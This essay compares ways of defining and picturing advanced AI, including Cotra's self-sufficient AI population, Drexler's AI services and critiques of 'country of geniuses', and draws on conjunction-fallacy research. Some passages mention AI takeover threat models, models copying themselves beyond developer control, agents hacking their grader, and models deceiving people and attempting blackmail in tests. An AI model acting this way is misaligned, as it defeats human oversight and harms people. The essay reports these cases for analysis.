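Companies and legislators have tried to make definitions of advanced AI more exact, but Ajeya Cotra objects that nobody can picture what the usual wording describes. In January 2026, people were arguing about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra thought it didn't, partly because it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that different people can easily take them to mean very different things. She would rather describe in detail the consequence that made an ability worth forecasting.

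She studies the possibility of AI taking over the world for a living, so her endpoint starts with a thought experiment. Suppose every human suddenly died. If the remaining AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, they would be what she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population.

This would require robots that could repair the power stations, buildings and chips, just to keep the existing AIs running. To multiply, the AIs might first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. Later they would need to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.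 Eventually they would have to do science that no human has done.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy, which is why she likes the description. Two people can agree that AI will soon match humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks" without discovering that one expects AI to be able to run a power grid alone in 2036 and the other finds that absurd.

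Her picture is also stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's charter. If AI could do 99% of the work of making chips but couldn't replace one essential part of a lithography machine, the AI population would eventually die out.

It is hard to check, though, because nobody can run the experiment and "indefinitely" has no end date. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nothing replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years, so an AI population running on its existing chips might look self-sufficient for a long time. Cotra herself expects a confusing period in which people still do scattered tasks in the AI industry and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

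### A cloud seen from inside

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because the term covers many related ideas. When people began using it in the early 2000s, each AI system could do one thing, such as filter spam or read zip codes. "AGI" referred to something much more general, and it was so far off that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Toner argues that today's best systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Of three people discussing AGI in 2026, one may mean OpenAI's o3 model with a few tools, another an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

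She advises people who expect AI to bring a sudden change to name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. She gives four examples:

| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | It could lead to an intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, permanent job losses |
| Self-sufficient AI | It could do without people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People should treat it very differently |

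When writers explain why a milestone would matter, readers can dispute the milestone and its predicted consequence separately. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for instance, can accept that AI will one day automate AI research and still doubt that this would lead to runaway progress.

Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She considers the word just as fuzzy but far enough from today's AI to be useful. It may not stay useful, since the U.S. Census Bureau already uses "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI software.

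Toner also agrees with Cotra about vividness. She recommends that people who expect a radical transformation describe milestones such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. This example is easy to remember and measurable. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so four years of such growth would take energy output beyond all the sunlight the planet receives. This calculation makes it clear that the claim predicts much more than a good decade.

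Dario Amodei had made a similar case in 2024. He included many details in his essay on powerful AI because he thought a concrete vision would advance discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even if most of the details proved wrong. The essay supports him on this point, because critics can dispute "ten times as many discoveries" more easily than "major benefits for science". But he also worried that descriptions of radical futures often have a science-fiction tone, which puts most people off and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

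### Do details make a forecast too believable?

Adding details to a story makes it less probable, because more things have to be true, but it can make the story feel more probable. In a famous experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice when she was a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. In general, for any two events A and B:

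*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(B)

Expertise doesn't prevent the mistake. Doctors made a version of it about patients' symptoms 91% of the time, and people who forecast for a living made it about world events. Tversky and Kahneman gave some people an event to estimate and gave others the same event with a possible cause attached. These were the average estimates for 1983:

| Who estimated | Event | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
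|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

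Nobody saw both versions of a question. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that the first group therefore had no reason to read "suspend relations" as "suspend relations without an invasion". He then asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to predictions.

A definition of AI can mislead people when they predict when AI will meet it, though the definition itself can't be probable or improbable. Each added requirement either delays that date or leaves it unchanged, but a longer description may also make the AI easier to imagine and so seem closer. Tversky and Kahneman didn't test this, though their results make it plausible.

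Vivid descriptions help when their details spell out what a forecast already implies, but they can mislead when the details add new conditions. Cotra's quartz mines and power stations don't add anything to her endpoint, because any AI population that survives alone needs materials and power. They show how much the endpoint requires, which should make a hasty forecaster more cautious. A story in which AI takes over in 2029 through a particular company and a particular cyberattack adds conditions, so it is much less probable than AI taking over at all.

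A vivid story can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who judge by scenarios favor outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, and neglect equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who finds the 2029 cyberattack far-fetched may dismiss the whole danger, although AI might take over by a route that nobody has described. Amodei tries to avoid this in his January 2026 essay. He lists several strange ways a model might turn destructive, such as concluding that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all other players, and says his argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

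Detail can be useful in forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast of 3% to 12% inflation with one of 6% to 9%. The narrower forecast is more likely to be wrong but may be more valuable because it tells people more. They also think scenarios are good for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, and that they mislead mainly when people use them to estimate how likely it is.

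They found a partial cure, too. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure can't be higher, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made the mistake. When the students also estimated how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%. A forecaster could treat a definition of AI the same way, by imagining 100 versions of the next five years and estimating in how many of them AI would meet each requirement and in how many it would meet them all. (Imagined futures are harder to count than men in a survey, so this may not work as well.)

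### Workers, geniuses and services

Comparing AI to people saves a lot of explanation. An employer who hears "drop-in remote worker" understands that the AI should take instructions, use the company's software and finish what it starts. But the employer may also assume things that nobody promised. A person who can write a legal brief can almost always fill in a web form and will usually remember next week what the client said today, but an employer can't safely assume either about AI.

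Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that such comparisons have distorted the whole subject. Minds are the only advanced intelligence people know, so they picture advanced AI as a mind. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even technical models of AI make this mistake. They leave out emotions and human values but keep a single decision maker that pursues goals. He contrasts intelligence that evolved with intelligence that people engineer:

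| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| How a new one comes into being | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| What it learns from | Its own experience | Pooled training data |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model |
| What it must be able to do | Get through life | Perform its task |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Pursuing goals in the world | Necessary | Optional |

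Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems rather than one artificial mind. Each system does a limited task, and some develop new services. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has, but use it only to choose better words. The collection would have general intelligence if it could do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and develop the next generation of AI. Karnofsky's PASTA could be a collection like this. It would not have to act as one agent. For example, a client could ask one service for a plan and pay a competing service to find the mistakes.

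In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus points out that separate, specialized systems could replace every job, one at a time, without any of them having general intelligence. Most functional definitions are compatible with this scenario, even though the images that go with them are not. Marcus intends his point as a criticism of defining AGI by economic value, but someone who wants to know what will happen to employment has good reason to use a definition that covers both general intelligence and a collection of specialized systems.

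Events have partly supported Drexler. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive made "country of geniuses" famous. But AI companies now also sell agents that work alone for hours, since customers often want to hand over a whole job. Drexler had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that people could combine services into a unified agent and that agents might also emerge by accident. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of newer essays, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" but allows that developers may still build unified agents. The essay *How and why to read Drexler on AI* argues that he says too little about when people might still want unified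 agents.

Drexler's words also carry assumptions. "Service" and "resource" suggest something passive that stays where people put it, like electricity, but the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that was grading them.

Human comparisons may also be partly accurate. Amodei argues in the January essay that models pick up humanlike motives and personalities from the human writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. If he is right, a word like "overzealous" might predict a model's behavior better than any comparison with a power supply. Drexler would answer that a model can reason about goals, and act on them during a task, without having a lasting goal. Calling the model a worker or a service doesn't help to answer whether it has lasting goals, but researchers can investigate this by testing whether models pursue the same aims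 from one task to the next.

### Who benefits from the image?

In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) treats "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and OpenAI's "intelligence too cheap to meter" as two halves of one fantasy, and hears echoes of earlier technological promises in both. The OpenAI phrase nearly quotes Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose 1954 prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" has not come true.

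Kate Aronoff made a more pointed version of this complaint in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, published in The New Republic in June 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and nearing a valuation of $1 trillion when Amodei published his proposals for regulating AI. Aronoff argues that he poses as someone with special knowledge of how to regulate his company but, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. His warnings are consistent with this interpretation, because only a very powerful product could threaten humanity, and investors like powerful products.

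The financial interest is large. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. In 2024, Amodei explained that he had said so little about AI's benefits partly because he thought that AI companies that praised their technology could sound like propagandists and that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own business.

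Still, a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Nils Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, when there was no AI worker to sell. Cotra, whose picture is more extreme than Amodei's, works for METR, a nonprofit. Big claims don't always serve companies' interests, either, since Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI declared AGI early.

A company's financial interest should lead people to give its word less weight when there is no other evidence. METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace deserves more weight than Amodei's impression of it, even though METR had to rely on the company's data.

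Vague images also help sellers, because they make promises hard to check. If a company promises that its software will resolve 82% of customer service requests, the customer can find out within a month whether it does. It is harder to tell whether a company has delivered "a country of geniuses", so the company can report progress for years. Amodei's six properties make his promise easier to check, but most people who repeat the phrase leave them out.

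### Whose work counts?

*Unsocial Intelligence*, an AI ethics conference paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), argues that calling something intelligent, like calling a person healthy, both describes it and judges it favorably. Anyone who defines AGI is therefore also deciding which abilities are worth having, usually without defending the choice.

OpenAI's charter explicitly measures AI by economically valuable work. Another test, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, requires AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Measures like these leave out unpaid work. For example, a nanny's day of looking after a child counts toward Karnofsky's condition on wages, but the same work done by the child's father doesn't.

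Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find several other choices that people seldom defend. Many definitions exclude physical work, which implies that mental work matters more. Researchers mostly test systems working alone, although people solve many of their hardest problems together. Researchers also usually treat intelligence as skill at achieving any goal. By that standard, a chemist who is brilliant at making nerve gas is highly intelligent, and the ability to see that nobody should make it is not part of intelligence.

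Using elite science as a benchmark for AI is also a choice. The paper mentions the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who emphasizes the flexibility people need to navigate a neighborhood, raise children or manage household finances more than the abilities of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates. By his standard, an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't safely look after a toddler is still far from human intelligence.

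Marcus dislikes economic definitions for a different reason. He considers them a retreat from the original meaning of AGI, which he takes to be intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's. The tests he and a colleague proposed include watching a film and explaining its plot and the characters' motives, and cooking competently in any kitchen. But this doesn't avoid the problem of choosing what to test, since he too had to decide that understanding films and cooking were good tests of that intelligence.

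Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think no definition can be free of values. They want people to state their values openly and the wider public to have a say in which values AI reflects. Anyone who proposes a functional definition can make their values clear by stating the definition's purpose. For example, a labor ministry may count only paid work because it has to plan for unemployment, without implying that a father's time is worthless.

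A definition can mislead when people reuse it for another purpose. Benjamin Mann's threshold of half of all jobs "weighted by money" gives one surgeon who earns $400,000 as much weight as ten care workers who earn $40,000 each. This weighting makes sense for estimating the effect on output, but it would badly mislead someone who needed to know how many people might lose their jobs.

Stating the purpose isn't enough, because measurements affect what people build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research showing that organizations that adopt a common measure begin to arrange their work around it and stop questioning it. If AI companies compete on tests drawn from banking and law, they will probably get better at banking and law first, whatever the tests' designers intended.

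### "Country of geniuses" in plain terms

Amodei offered the phrase as a summary of his six properties, but each part of it suggests things that the properties don't include:

| Words | What they suggest | What the definition specifies |
|---|---|---|
| "Country" | A people with a government, common aims, land and industry | Millions of copies that can work separately or together |
| "Geniuses" | Individuals who each have original ideas | Copies of one model that solves problems better than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields |
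| "In a datacenter" | Something shut up in a building | No body, but internet access and control of machines elsewhere |

"Country" is the most misleading of the three. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Amodei for treating the quality of AI models as decisive in the rivalry between the United States and China. A country that wants AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers, supply chains and organized forces. Amodei's geniuses would have none of these, so they would have to buy, steal or build them, or work for a government that already had them.

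Bauschard also accuses Amodei of a contradiction. In his September essay, Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but when he turns to China he assumes that AI would obey the Chinese government. Both dangers could be real, since nobody knows which will happen. But Amodei's thought experiment about a security adviser pictures AI as a country, which could be either a rival or an army for hire, so a reader can easily miss that the two dangers require opposite assumptions.

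The conjunction experiments apply when people estimate when the country will arrive, because someone who imagines it as a single thing may never work out the chance of getting all six properties together. Suppose each property has an 80% chance of being in place by a certain date. If the six were independent, the chance of having them all would be only 26% (0.8^6). But one advance could bring several of them at once, so the real figure is probably between 26% and 80%.

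The image also comes from the head of a company that hopes to build what it describes, and top scientists are its standard for AI. That standard suits a forecast about curing cancer, where new discoveries are badly needed. It is less suitable for a forecast about a disease that already has a cheap vaccine, where the difficulty is getting the vaccine to people.

In plain terms, the definition would be roughly that a company can run at least a million copies of an AI model, each of which thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, solves problems better than the best specialists in most fields relevant to research, uses a computer more skillfully than anyone, and can work for days or weeks, alone or with other copies. This wording is less memorable, but it keeps everything that Amodei's argument about biology depends on. The argument doesn't depend on comparing the copies to a nation, because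 he expects faster discovery to come from having more researchers who are better and quicker.

Part of Amodei's warning about security also holds without the comparison to a country, since a million fast, expert hackers would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. But the plain version gives no reason to think the copies would want anything, so that part of the warning needs separate evidence. Amodei offers some when he reports that models have deceived people and attempted blackmail in tests. The plain version also leaves out who gives the copies their orders and which accounts, money and machines they can use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count these as power rather than capability, and a security adviser would need to know them before deciding how serious the threat was.

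### Pictures and thresholds

"Country of geniuses" works well as a description in conversation but poorly as a threshold for action. It got newspapers and security officials to consider what a very large supply of expert labor might do, which few of them would have done after reading about tokens and training runs. A description used in conversation can get many details wrong as long as it makes people think about the right thing, because a confused listener can ask questions. But a minister told to act "when the country of geniuses arrives" would have no idea what to look for. One or two measurable parts of the definition would be more useful to the minister, such as how many copies of its best model a company can run, or whether the model can break into well-defended computers.

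Another reason Cotra's endpoint, a self-sufficient AI population, would make a poor threshold is that AI might gain control of the world much earlier, while it still depended on people for physical work and got their help by deceiving or threatening them. Cotra therefore says that nobody should wait for that endpoint before taking precautions. The endpoint is still closely tied to the danger she worries about, because AI could not kill everyone without destroying itself until it could survive without people.

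A vivid description can still help people choose an earlier threshold. Cotra suggests asking what an AI trying to become self-sufficient would do first, and watching for those steps. One sign might be a model copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and a company could already test for this.

The remote worker has come closest to being both a vivid description and a threshold. Mann's hiring trial makes the description less vivid, but it would let someone test whether AI had reached the threshold.
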